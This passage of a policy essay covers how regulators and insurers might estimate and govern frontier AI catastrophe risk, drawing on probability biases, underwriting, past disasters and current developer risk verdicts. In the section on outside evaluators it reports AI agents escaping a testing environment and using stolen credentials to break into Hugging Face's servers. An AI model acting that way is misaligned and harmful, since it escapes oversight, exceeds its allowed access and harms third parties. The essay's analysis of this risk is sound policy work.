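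Nobody can give an official the exact probability of an AI catastrophe. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums of money that compared exact probabilities with ambiguous ones. Many people paid nothing for insurance in either case, but when the probability was ambiguous, fewer paid nothing and the others offered more. Ambiguity might therefore push decisions about AI towards overreaction, although these people were insuring themselves and an official decides for others. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) summarises the evidence as showing that people give too much weight to low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones.

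People can also neglect the probability of an outcome because the outcome is vivid. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, people would pay $1 at 1% and $18 at 99%. They would therefore pay 18 times as much at the higher probability to avoid losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. The shocks were hypothetical, but the result is a reason for caution when commissioning detailed scenarios. A minister who has just read a vivid account of an epidemic may respond in much the same way to a probability of 1 in 1,000 as to one of 1 in 100,000.

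Restating a yearly risk over a longer period can help people who would otherwise ignore it. In a 2006 experiment by Carmen Keller and colleagues, people rated the risk of a flood as higher when they read that it had a 33% chance of happening in 40 years than when they read the equivalent figure of 1% each year. Paul Slovic and colleagues found in 1978 that people were more inclined to wear seat belts after seeing the risk for a lifetime of 40,000 car trips instead of a single trip.

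The invented grid collapse, at 0.5% a year, has an 18% chance of happening within 40 years. The engineered epidemic, at 1 in 10,000 a year, has only a 0.4% chance. But 40 years is far too long a period for frontier AI. Because the choice of period affects how alarming a risk looks, a report could give the yearly figure next to one for the period the decision covers, such as the three years a model might stay in use.

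### Does underwriting correct both errors?

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit claim that the discipline of underwriting would prevent catastrophizing about AI, because underwriters would play down the least plausible scenarios. Underwriting could also counter complacency, since someone who has to estimate the frequency of an event can't forget about it. Both effects are plausible, but the essay cites no trial of either. The Treasury also doesn't ask insurers for frequencies in its data call, which is the essay's main precedent.

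The history of terrorism insurance offers clearer evidence of complacency than of overreaction. Before September 2001, American insurers mostly didn't charge for the terrorism cover in their commercial policies, even though terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. After the 2001 attacks, insurers began excluding terrorism, but this doesn't prove that they overestimated the risk, because an insurer that has just lost a lot of capital has other reasons to withdraw cover.

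Underwriters also react to ambiguity. In surveys from around 1990, Kunreuther, the psychologist Robin Hogarth and colleagues found that insurance professionals wanted higher premiums when a probability was uncertain than when it was well established, even when the best estimate was the same. That may be sensible pricing, but a regulator who read such premiums as probabilities would overestimate the risk. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit stress that underwriters are used to making estimates with money at stake, but an insurer that misjudges a hypothetical attack in a data call loses no money.

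A detailed story can also mislead experts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Its average was 0.47%, although the two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed AI scenario could mislead underwriters in the same way.

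No trial has yet tested the claim that underwriting disciplines judgments about AI risk. A cheap trial would give some underwriters a vivid scenario and others a dry summary of the same facts, then compare their estimates of how often such an event would occur. If the vivid scenario led to much higher estimates, underwriting would not be providing the promised discipline.

### When one inflated estimate crosses a red line

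Carpenter and colleagues analyse what happens when the underwriters fail. The PKRE, the total for observed and imagined events, starts below the regulator's red-line threshold. Then a new scenario involving an enormous loss alarms the underwriters, who overestimate how often it would happen or how much it would cost, and so push the PKRE above the threshold.

The damage depends on how many earlier estimates there are, because the model averages the rounds for each kind of risk. After R rounds,

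new average = old average + (new estimate − old average) ÷ R

Suppose a sound estimate would be $5bn a year, but one round produces $45bn. If every other round produces $5bn, the average is $25bn after 2 rounds and $7bn after 20. A regulator with a red line at $15bn would therefore halt the technology after 2 rounds but not after 20. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues conclude that false alarms are more likely early in the process.

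This dilution works only if the rounds re-estimate the same quantity. If each round covers a separate risk, the agency has to add the results, and the whole error stays in the total:

| How the agency combines the rounds | 2 rounds, one inflated | 20 rounds, one inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Averages estimates of one risk | $25bn instead of $5bn | $7bn instead of $5bn |
| Adds estimates of separate risks | $50bn instead of $10bn | $140bn instead of $100bn |

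A long programme that keeps finding new kinds of catastrophe is therefore no better protected against error than a short one, and it has more chances to include an inflated estimate. The remedy is to have several underwriters re-estimate each risk, starting with those that contribute most to the total.

Averaging also dilutes correct alarms. If the $45bn estimate was right and the other nineteen rounds missed something, the average of $7bn is far too low. An agency that sees one estimate nine times as high as the rest should find out why before averaging.

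Carpenter and colleagues also consider frightening stories that meet calm underwriters. In this version, the underwriters lower their frequency as the imagined calamity grows. The reduction has to outweigh what the larger loss would otherwise add to the average, which is the previous frequency divided by the number of rounds for every extra dollar of loss. With a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and two rounds, each extra $1tn of imagined loss would add $0.5bn a year. (The printed inequality can't hold as it stands, because it requires a negative number to exceed a positive one. It makes sense only as a comparison of sizes.)

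An event that costs $1tn and happens once in 1,000 years adds $1bn to the expected annual loss. If the writer raises the cost to $10tn and the underwriters leave the frequency alone, the event adds $10bn. Cutting the frequency to once in 5,000 years brings that down to $2bn, and cutting it to once in 10,000 years brings it back to $1bn. To stop exaggeration from raising the total, underwriters must therefore cut the frequency by at least the same factor as the writer raises the loss.

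But some losses really are that large. Under a power law with α equal to 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. An underwriter who instead cut the frequency fiftyfold would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. Scepticism that grows with the size of the loss therefore protects against overreaction but makes complacency about the worst events more likely, and nobody knows how much of it is right for AI. The best argument for such scepticism is that separating underwriters from scenario writers at least lets someone say that a terrifying scenario is improbable.

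### Swine flu, pandemic planning and an asteroid

Governments have faced similar choices about other rare dangers. In February 1976, tests showed that soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, had caught a flu virus that experts linked to the pandemic of 1918. One soldier had died. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic and recommended vaccinating the whole population. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the president's budget director that projections put American deaths from the virus at one million that year. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135m to vaccinate everyone in the country.

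No epidemic followed. Vaccination began in October anyway and reached more than 40 million people. Officials suspended it in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the affair in 1978 for the next health secretary. They criticised the government for deciding more in March than it had to, and for failing to prepare to reconsider. Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine in the spring, but nobody had to commit to injecting it until the autumn. Ford could have ordered the vaccine and set a date in September to decide whether to use it, with an outbreak beyond Fort Dix as the main test. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu might spread faster than clinics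 could vaccinate people, so stockpiled vaccine might come too late. That argument was serious in March but weakened with every month that passed without an outbreak, and the plan never required anyone to reconsider it.

British planners before 2020 made a different mistake. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic. An international index published in 2019 had ranked the United Kingdom second in the world for health security, but the country's main pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It dealt largely with coping with the sick and the dead. Planners assumed that they couldn't stop the virus from spreading, so they had done little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

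Planning for flu was reasonable, since flu had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but it was a mistake to prepare for hardly anything else. In its 2017 public risk register, the government suggested that a new infectious disease other than flu might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 in Britain. Officials had rehearsed a closer scenario in 2016, an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for work on quarantine, but the main plan remained a flu plan. An agency can write a good scenario and still learn nothing from it if nobody has to change a plan as a result. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios instead of a single "reasonable worst case", and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

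The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 went better. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025, the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 had passed 1%. Astronomers and space agencies had agreed years earlier that, at that level, an international warning network would notify governments and, if the object was large enough, a group of space agencies would start to consider missions. The network sent its notice on 29 January.

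NASA's estimate climbed to 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% within a week. Astronomers weren't surprised, because they knew such estimates can rise before falling sharply. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 1.2 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers about 1% of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to about 3%. If later observations shorten the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls almost to zero.

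The agreed thresholds had committed people only to sending a warning, making more observations and starting to plan, and nobody launched a spacecraft at 3%. An AI regulator can copy this arrangement more easily than it can get comparable evidence. Better telescope data were certain to settle the question within a few years, whereas no observation will show where an engineered epidemic is heading.

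### Acting in steps

A regulator can apply the same idea to an AI model by taking stronger measures as the evidence of danger gets stronger. For instance, it might monitor users more closely after a worrying laboratory result, limit access to vetted customers after a trial in which the model helped novices, and withdraw the model after evidence of an actual attempt. The regulator then doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and banning the model. But this approach depends on having time to strengthen the measures. If a model went from harmless to dangerous in one release, or if an attack came without warning, the regulator would still have only weak measures in place.

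Triggers set in advance make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result, or for a frightened minister to overreact to a mild one. Like capability thresholds, they work best when they depend on something testers can observe, since an estimated probability may cross a threshold only because the panel has changed. But triggers cover only the dangers somebody thought of, developers may be tempted to aim just below them, and whoever set them can usually change them. A regulator can make quiet changes harder by publishing the triggers and requiring a public explanation for any revision.

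An expiry date forces someone to defend a restriction again or let it end, which would have helped in 1976. But renewal can become routine. Congress meant the terrorism insurance programme to last three years and has kept extending it. A useful safeguard can also lapse because the legislature is busy with something else. It is better for the law to require a new risk estimate before the vote, so that legislators have to consider the evidence.

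Mistakes are easier to correct when institutions take reversible steps first. A developer can restore access to a model on its own servers within hours, and a regulator can lift a temporary limit if the worry proves unfounded. However, some people may suffer permanent harm before a step is reversed. A start-up that loses its only product for six months may close, and a patient who goes without a needed treatment may die. Reversible steps can also be too weak, and after taking several, officials may think they have dealt with a danger they have only postponed.

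The regulator should also say in advance what would end the measure. This is especially hard for AI, because the absence of a disaster is such weak evidence of safety. Suppose an official considers an epidemic frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year and one of 1 in 10,000 equally likely. After ten years without an epidemic, the official should still give the higher frequency a probability of 49.8%. A condition such as "no incidents for a year" would therefore end almost any restriction without showing that it was unnecessary. Better conditions address the risk that prompted the restriction. A limit on a model that might help people make pathogens could end when outside testers fail to get past its safeguards, or when DNA suppliers screen all their orders. Even then, officials may hesitate to lift the limit, because they would be blamed if something went wrong soon afterwards.

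### Resilience or early restriction?

Some measures are useful whichever estimate is right. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to depend on controlling the models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued for helping society adapt to AI as well as controlling which systems people build and use.

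The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, which includes preparations that stop a shock from causing harm and those that limit the damage. Its "no regret" policies include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add screening synthetic DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and paying people to find flaws in the software used by places like hospitals and power grids. Most of these measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

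Whether a policy is "no regret" depends on its price. Suppose a resilience programme reduces the losses from the cloud failure, the grid collapse and the epidemic by a fifth. The expected annual loss from all three runs from $2.7bn to $22.5bn, depending on how frequent the epidemic is, so the programme saves between $0.54bn and $4.5bn a year. At $0.5bn a year, it is worth buying whatever the frequency. At $2bn, it costs more than it saves if the epidemic is very rare, so the decision again depends on the estimate. But this calculation omits a benefit, since a hospital with backup power can also cope with disasters nobody has imagined.

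Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting who can have capable models would delay their spread by a few months at most, because other developers soon catch up. Keeping such models scarce for longer would take increasingly intrusive controls, and a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat them all. They point out that defenders responded to earlier waves of cyberattacks with better software and faster repairs, without restricting access to computers, though they admit the transition was painful.

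The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, thinks AI is different because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He thinks this justifies stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The strongest argument for his view is that some harm can't be undone. A society can't recover from extinction the way a software company can repair a flaw after an attack, and it may be unable to remove a group that has used AI to seize control. Humanity would probably survive a pandemic, but even then, better hospitals wouldn't bring back the people who died in the first weeks.

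Resilience is also slow to build. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a government can restrict a company with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that this is partly why governments have neglected it. Meanwhile, more things need protecting. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

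The two approaches can support each other, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept when they say that testing before release could give defenders more time. Suppose a new model would add $1bn a month to expected losses until defenders finish nine months of repairs. If defenders start work at once and the developer delays the release by six months, the public faces three months of extra risk instead of nine, which cuts expected losses by $6bn. If defenders start only when the model is released, the delay only postpones the nine months of extra risk. A regulator who imposes a delay should therefore specify what work must be done in that time and who will do it.

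A few resilience measures conflict with caution. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends promoting competition and open model releases so that defenders have access to good AI, but acknowledges that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, which is difficult once a developer has published a model's weights. A government could start the cheap, broadly useful measures without waiting for a better risk estimate, and use early restrictions mainly for steps that can't be undone. For example, if a model's dangers are still unclear, defenders might get supervised access for some months before anyone decides whether to publish the weights.

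## Dividing the work among institutions

If a single office wrote the scenarios, estimated the losses, set the decision rule and approved or rejected each release, it would work quickly, but nobody outside it could tell whether it had based the decision on the estimate or chosen the estimate to suit the decision. Dividing these tasks among institutions makes it harder to choose an estimate that way. It also takes longer, and people who never talk to each other may answer the wrong question.

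### Separating writers from underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues separate scenario writing from underwriting so that underwriters can treat a scenario sceptically. Someone who has spent three months writing about an engineered epidemic has reasons to find it likely, and an underwriter with no stake in the scenario can more easily give it a frequency close to zero. However, Carpenter and colleagues assume the two groups are independent, and their model leaves out anything the groups might learn from each other.

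The underwriters and the scenario's writer would need some contact. In the paper's nerve-agent scenario, 5,000 people ride in contaminated subway cars between 7:30 and 9:30 a.m., when the subway shuts down. An underwriter would want to know why it shuts down then, since closing it an hour earlier could cut the number of people exposed by more than half. Two underwriters who guess differently will report different losses even if they agree about everything else. The agency can let underwriters submit written questions and send the answers to all of them. This provides the missing details without giving the writer a chance to argue for a high frequency.

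The agency should also hire more than one team of writers. Carpenter and colleagues expect a team to become more efficient with practice, but warn that it may lose the benefit of different approaches if it works repeatedly on one kind of risk.

### From the Red Book to *Understanding Risk*

Americans have argued for decades about whether the people who assess a risk should also decide what to do about it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances caused bitter disputes. Some critics wanted to move risk assessment from the regulators to a separate body. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book.

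The committee behind it told agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and choosing a response. But it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation, because the basic problem was a lack of data, which reorganisation wouldn't fix, and because a separate body would respond less well to regulators' need for timely reports. The committee had also compared four agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure. D. Warner North, one of its members, wrote in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the remedy was a better process, not new institutional arrangements.

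The committee wanted agencies to write down each assessment, explain their choice of methods and have independent scientists review the result. It also recommended uniform guidelines to settle in advance some choices that are partly scientific and partly matters of policy, such as which mathematical model to use when estimating the effects of a low dose from those of a high one.

Choosing how to average forecasts of AI risk is a similar case. Two kinds of average can put the same forecasts on opposite sides of a limit, so a regulator could get either verdict by choosing the average after seeing the forecasts. A guideline that fixes the kind of average before anyone answers prevents this. The committee would have let assessors depart from a guideline when they had unusual evidence, which is reasonable if they have to explain why in writing.

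According to *Expanding the Rationale for Analysis and Deliberation* (Bradbury 1998), the council still endorsed a two-step approach in 1989, with experts establishing the facts before society evaluated them. A later committee moved away from this in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996). It complained mainly that assessors could do careful science on the wrong question. For example, in 1994 the Environmental Protection Agency finished a 2,000-page, $6m reassessment of dioxin that drew on about $1bn of research. Much of the controversy behind it concerned how strongly dioxin causes cancer. But an official deciding where to allow a waste incinerator also had to consider other chemicals, other illnesses and whether the neighbourhood already had more than its share of toxic sites.

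Another of the committee's examples, an incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, is closer to the situation in frontier AI. Engineers ran test burns there to reduce uncertainty about the risk. Some opponents worried that by the time the tests were over, so much money would have been spent on the plant that the government couldn't refuse it, whatever the results. A regulator that first looks at an AI model after the developer has paid to train it is in much the same position. It would do better to agree on the tests and the decision rule with the developer before training starts.

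The National Academies committee concluded that officials, analysts and the people affected should frame the question together and stay in contact as the work proceeds. It thought that separating risk assessment from risk management too strictly had encouraged agencies to treat the description of a risk as a summary written at the end. But it still considered the distinction useful for protecting the analysis from political pressure.

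Wide consultation is slow and expensive. The National Academies committee called these practical concerns legitimate and accepted a simple standard procedure for many routine decisions. People who benefit from delay can also use consultation to cause it. Developers release new models every few months, so a regulator can't hold a year of hearings on each one, but it could hold hearings once on the procedure and reuse the result.

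The two reports are compatible if contact between the official and the underwriters depends on the stage of the work. At the start, the official, the writers, the underwriters and some representatives of the public would agree on the options, the period and the kinds of harm to include. The underwriters would then make their estimates without showing drafts to the official. Afterwards the official could ask for an explanation or for another case, but couldn't change the estimates. The official could still frame the question in a biased way at the start, which is the best reason to include other people in that discussion.

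### Choosing a host

Some organisation has to run the exercise. The four main candidates have different strengths:

| Host | Whom it can compel to answer | What it knows best | Cost | Likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | Insurers | Financial losses | Low, if it extends an existing data call | Ministers worried about the budget |
| Safety regulator | Developers, if the law allows | Models and safeguards | High, because technical staff are scarce | Developers, and fear of blame |
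| Independent institute | Nobody | Scenarios | Moderate | Its funders |
| Industry body | Members, by contract | Private data | Low for taxpayers | Its members |

The best argument for using a finance ministry is its legal power over insurers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit doubt that, without government pressure, insurers would supply their underwriting skills on the Treasury's scale. In the terrorism data call, a contractor collects insurers' answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. Anonymity may make insurers more candid, but the Treasury can't tell from totals how much they disagree or which of them estimate well. A ministry would also depend on others for knowledge of AI, and its power over insurers wouldn't help it get test results from developers.

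A safety regulator with suitable powers could demand those results and judge whether a safeguard works. But after approving a model, it would have a reason not to raise its estimate of the risk, since that would cast doubt on its decision. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which began the WASH-1400 reactor study, had a worse conflict of interest because it both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Congress abolished the agency in a 1974 law and gave its regulatory role to a separate commission.

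An independent institute can displease both ministers and developers, at least while its funding is secure. Carpenter and colleagues mention RAND, the research organisation MITRE and the Georgetown Wargaming Society as models, and expect costs to fall as such a body gains experience. They also point out that a good scenario may be a public good, because everyone can use it once it is published. Private firms will therefore tend to fund too few scenarios, which is an argument for public funding. The institute's main weakness is that developers could withhold embarrassing information from it.

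Industry bodies have data that outsiders lack, and they have sometimes used it well. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. But electrical fires were common, so insurers could see from their claims whether safer products helped. An industry body that underestimated the risk of an AI catastrophe might not find out for decades.

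Splitting the work among several institutions seems better than looking for one ideal institution. In the United States, an institute could write the scenarios under a public contract, the Treasury could require insurers to estimate each scenario's losses and frequency, and a regulator with power over developers could make the final decision. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that governments or market bodies, such as the Federal Insurance Office, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Council of Lloyd's, commission AI catastrophe scenarios. Under a split, each body may blame the others when something goes wrong, so the law should name the official who answers for the final decision.

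### Who gains from a high or low estimate

Developers usually gain from low estimates, which bring fewer restrictions and cheaper insurance. Insurers can gain from high estimates, which help them justify higher premiums or requests for the government to share losses. But competition for customers can also lead insurers to charge too little. Suppose five insurers put the expected annual loss on a policy at $6m, $8m, $10m, $12m and $14m, and the average of $10m is right. If each charges what it expects to lose, the customer will choose the $6m policy, and its insurer will lose an average of $4m a year. An insurer's bias therefore depends on whether it is selling a policy or lobbying for public support.

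Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in 2026 for relying on insurers instead of auditors chosen by developers. An auditor may lose a paying client by being strict and may lose little if it is lenient and a disaster follows, whereas a lenient insurer has to pay claims. This only works if developers must buy insurance, because otherwise a developer that dislikes an insurer's verdict can go without it.

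It also works much less well for losses that no insurer could pay. Take an insurer with $20bn of capital that covers the invented engineered epidemic, which costs $20tn. The most it can lose is $20bn, a thousandth of the damage:

| Frequency of the epidemic | Society's expected annual loss | Insurer's expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 years | $2bn | $2m |
| 1 in 1,000 years | $20bn | $20m |

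Getting the frequency wrong by a factor of ten would cost the insurer $18m a year on average. It could lose as much through a small mistake in its motor policies, so it has little financial reason to study the epidemic carefully. If the lower frequency is right, an insurer that ignores the epidemic also has a 99.9% chance of going ten years without a claim for it. Policy limits would further reduce the amount it could lose. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but they think catastrophes affecting a whole society need other arrangements, such as catastrophe bonds, government support or a mutual insurer for AI developers.

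Even for smaller losses, having money at stake hasn't yet made insurers attentive to AI. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents sits in existing policies that weren't priced for it. In one survey they cite, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap is only suggestive. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows.)

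Cyber insurance is another reason for doubt. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff drew on it in a 2025 paper about the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance. Sceptics point out that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades. Earlier research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers who manage the response to a data breach often discourage investigators from writing detailed reports, because plaintiffs might obtain them. Insurers then can't learn which precautions would have prevented the breach. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major AI claim, which would help if courts and lawyers allowed it.

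A mutual insurer would also give developers a reason to watch each other if each had to pay part of the cost of a disaster caused by any of them. Under a similar arrangement, American reactor operators all contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. But the members of an AI mutual would share an interest in making AI look safe. They might police each other's carelessness while agreeing on a low risk estimate for the whole industry, so the mutual would still need outside estimates.

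### Contact with outside evaluators

Underwriters and regulators depend on what developers' employees tell them, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how easily this reliance can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

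On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

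Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

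The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Developers have legitimate secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use, and must be able to discipline people who reveal them. But employees will probably say less when they can't tell which conversations could get them fired, even if these dismissals were justified. If an evaluator hears about only three of every ten near misses, an estimate based on its report could be less than a third of what it should be.

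A written agreement made before an evaluation starts would protect both sides. It could list what employees may share, name someone outside the company's management to settle doubtful cases quickly, and let the evaluator publish a list of requests the company refused. The agreement can't cover everything, since the most important information may be something nobody expected to find, but it would make it easier to tell a leak from an honest answer. If a regulator also chose and paid the evaluator, the developer would have one fewer way to influence the result.

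### What to publish

Carpenter and colleagues want the agency to publish each scenario with the revised estimates. Outside experts could then find mistakes, and hospitals or transit systems could prepare without waiting for instructions. WASH-1400 shows the value of outside criticism, since the regulator withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figure only after an independent review.

A published scenario could also give attackers ideas. Carpenter and colleagues concede this and add that misaligned AI systems might learn from scenarios too, so some may have to stay private. But secrecy makes scenarios harder to share and combine, and officials may be tempted to keep a weak estimate secret to avoid embarrassment.

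Underwriters and attackers often need different parts of a scenario. To estimate the losses from an epidemic, an underwriter needs to know how many people fall ill, how fast the disease spreads and how long factories stay closed, but not how to make the pathogen. The agency could publish the consequences, the estimates and the reasoning behind them, and show the method of attack only to reviewers with security clearance. For a repairable flaw, it could withhold the details until a fixed date, as security researchers commonly do with software. Separating consequences from methods works less well when the idea itself is dangerous, because even a vague description might be enough for an attacker.

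### Keeping a record

Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk-management standards include recording, reporting, monitoring and review. For an AI decision, the record should contain the estimate and its range, the rule, the decision and any dissent. An entry might read:

> The estimated frequency of an epidemic is 1 in 10,000 per year, with a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. One underwriter dissents, preferring 1 in 1,000. Under the cost–loss rule, the safeguard was rejected at $2bn a year. The decision will be reviewed in four months, or sooner if a trial shows that a model helps novices.

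A year later, anyone could see whether a new decision came from new evidence or from a different rule. Recording the dissent matters because the dissenter may turn out to be right, and because people are more willing to go along with a decision when they know their objection is on file. Dissenters may also write objections only to protect themselves, so each dissent should include the figure its author would have used.

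Nobody can score the epidemic estimate within a useful time, but the same underwriters can forecast nearer events. They might estimate the chance that outside testers will get past a safeguard within six months, or that a company selling synthetic DNA will fail a surprise inspection. Their scores on these forecasts, like scores on Cooke's test questions, can help decide how much weight each underwriter should get. Refused models provide little evidence for scoring, because a regulator that releases only the models it considers safe will learn about some of the dangers it missed but almost nothing about the models it refused without good reason.

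Each entry also needs a review date. Trout and colleagues write that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, so an annual review would often be too late. The review should happen earlier if there is a new model or a serious incident.

The following table sets out who would do what, and what might show that the arrangement is failing.

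| Role | Duties | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario writers | Describe specific catastrophes and ways to stop them | New scenarios closely resemble old ones |
| Underwriters and forecasters | Estimate frequency and loss, with reasons | Estimates drift towards what the official wants |
| Host | Collects answers and shields estimators from pressure | Firms ignore requests, or funders see drafts |
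| Developers | Supply test results and incident reports | Employees stop talking to evaluators |
| Outside evaluators | Test models and list refused requests | The developer controls what they see and publish |
| Decision-maker | Sets the rule in advance and explains the decision | The rule changes after the estimate arrives |
| Record-keeper | Logs decisions and dissent, scores forecasts, calls reviews | Review dates pass and nobody reopens the file |

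## How verdicts on frontier AI risk are reached now

Developers still make most decisions about frontier AI. They write the threat scenarios, run the tests, set the thresholds and decide whether to release the model. Outside evaluators, regulators and insurers have more influence than they did a year ago, but they mostly respond to a verdict the developer has already reached. That verdict is usually a word such as "low", or a finding that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold.

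### The biology verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon. This wording comes from MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the same decision for the previous model, Mythos 5.1.

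The main evidence came from exercises in which people worked on a difficult scientific task for up to 16 hours with the model's help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests. In one task, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

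The model therefore saved people a lot of time on plans that probably wouldn't work, and it was reasonable to conclude that the model couldn't replace a team's best experts. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he wants to know what higher score would have changed it, and he describes such assessments as "a function of vibes". He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

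His first complaint is easy to fix. If feasibility scores rose by one point with each release, no single release would look alarming, and nobody would have to say which score crossed the threshold. Anthropic could prevent this by announcing before the next test that, for example, two reports scoring 6 or more would count as crossing CB-2. The number would be partly arbitrary, but Anthropic would have chosen it before knowing the result.

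The second complaint is harder to fix because these exercises are small. If one attempt in 20 would produce a workable plan, 16 independent attempts would all fail 44% of the time. Sixteen hours is also short compared with the months a state laboratory could spend. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on such labour-intensive exercises, and that its newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

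Like other test results, this evidence is only one input to a risk estimate. Anthropic's verdict didn't depend on any figure for attempted attacks or deaths. Anthropic made the decision, and outsiders could object only by publishing criticism.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports on all its models, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for another risk, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low".

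METR reviewed the August report as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the November verdict on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. A reviewer can therefore accept the risk estimate and still think the company has misapplied its own rule.

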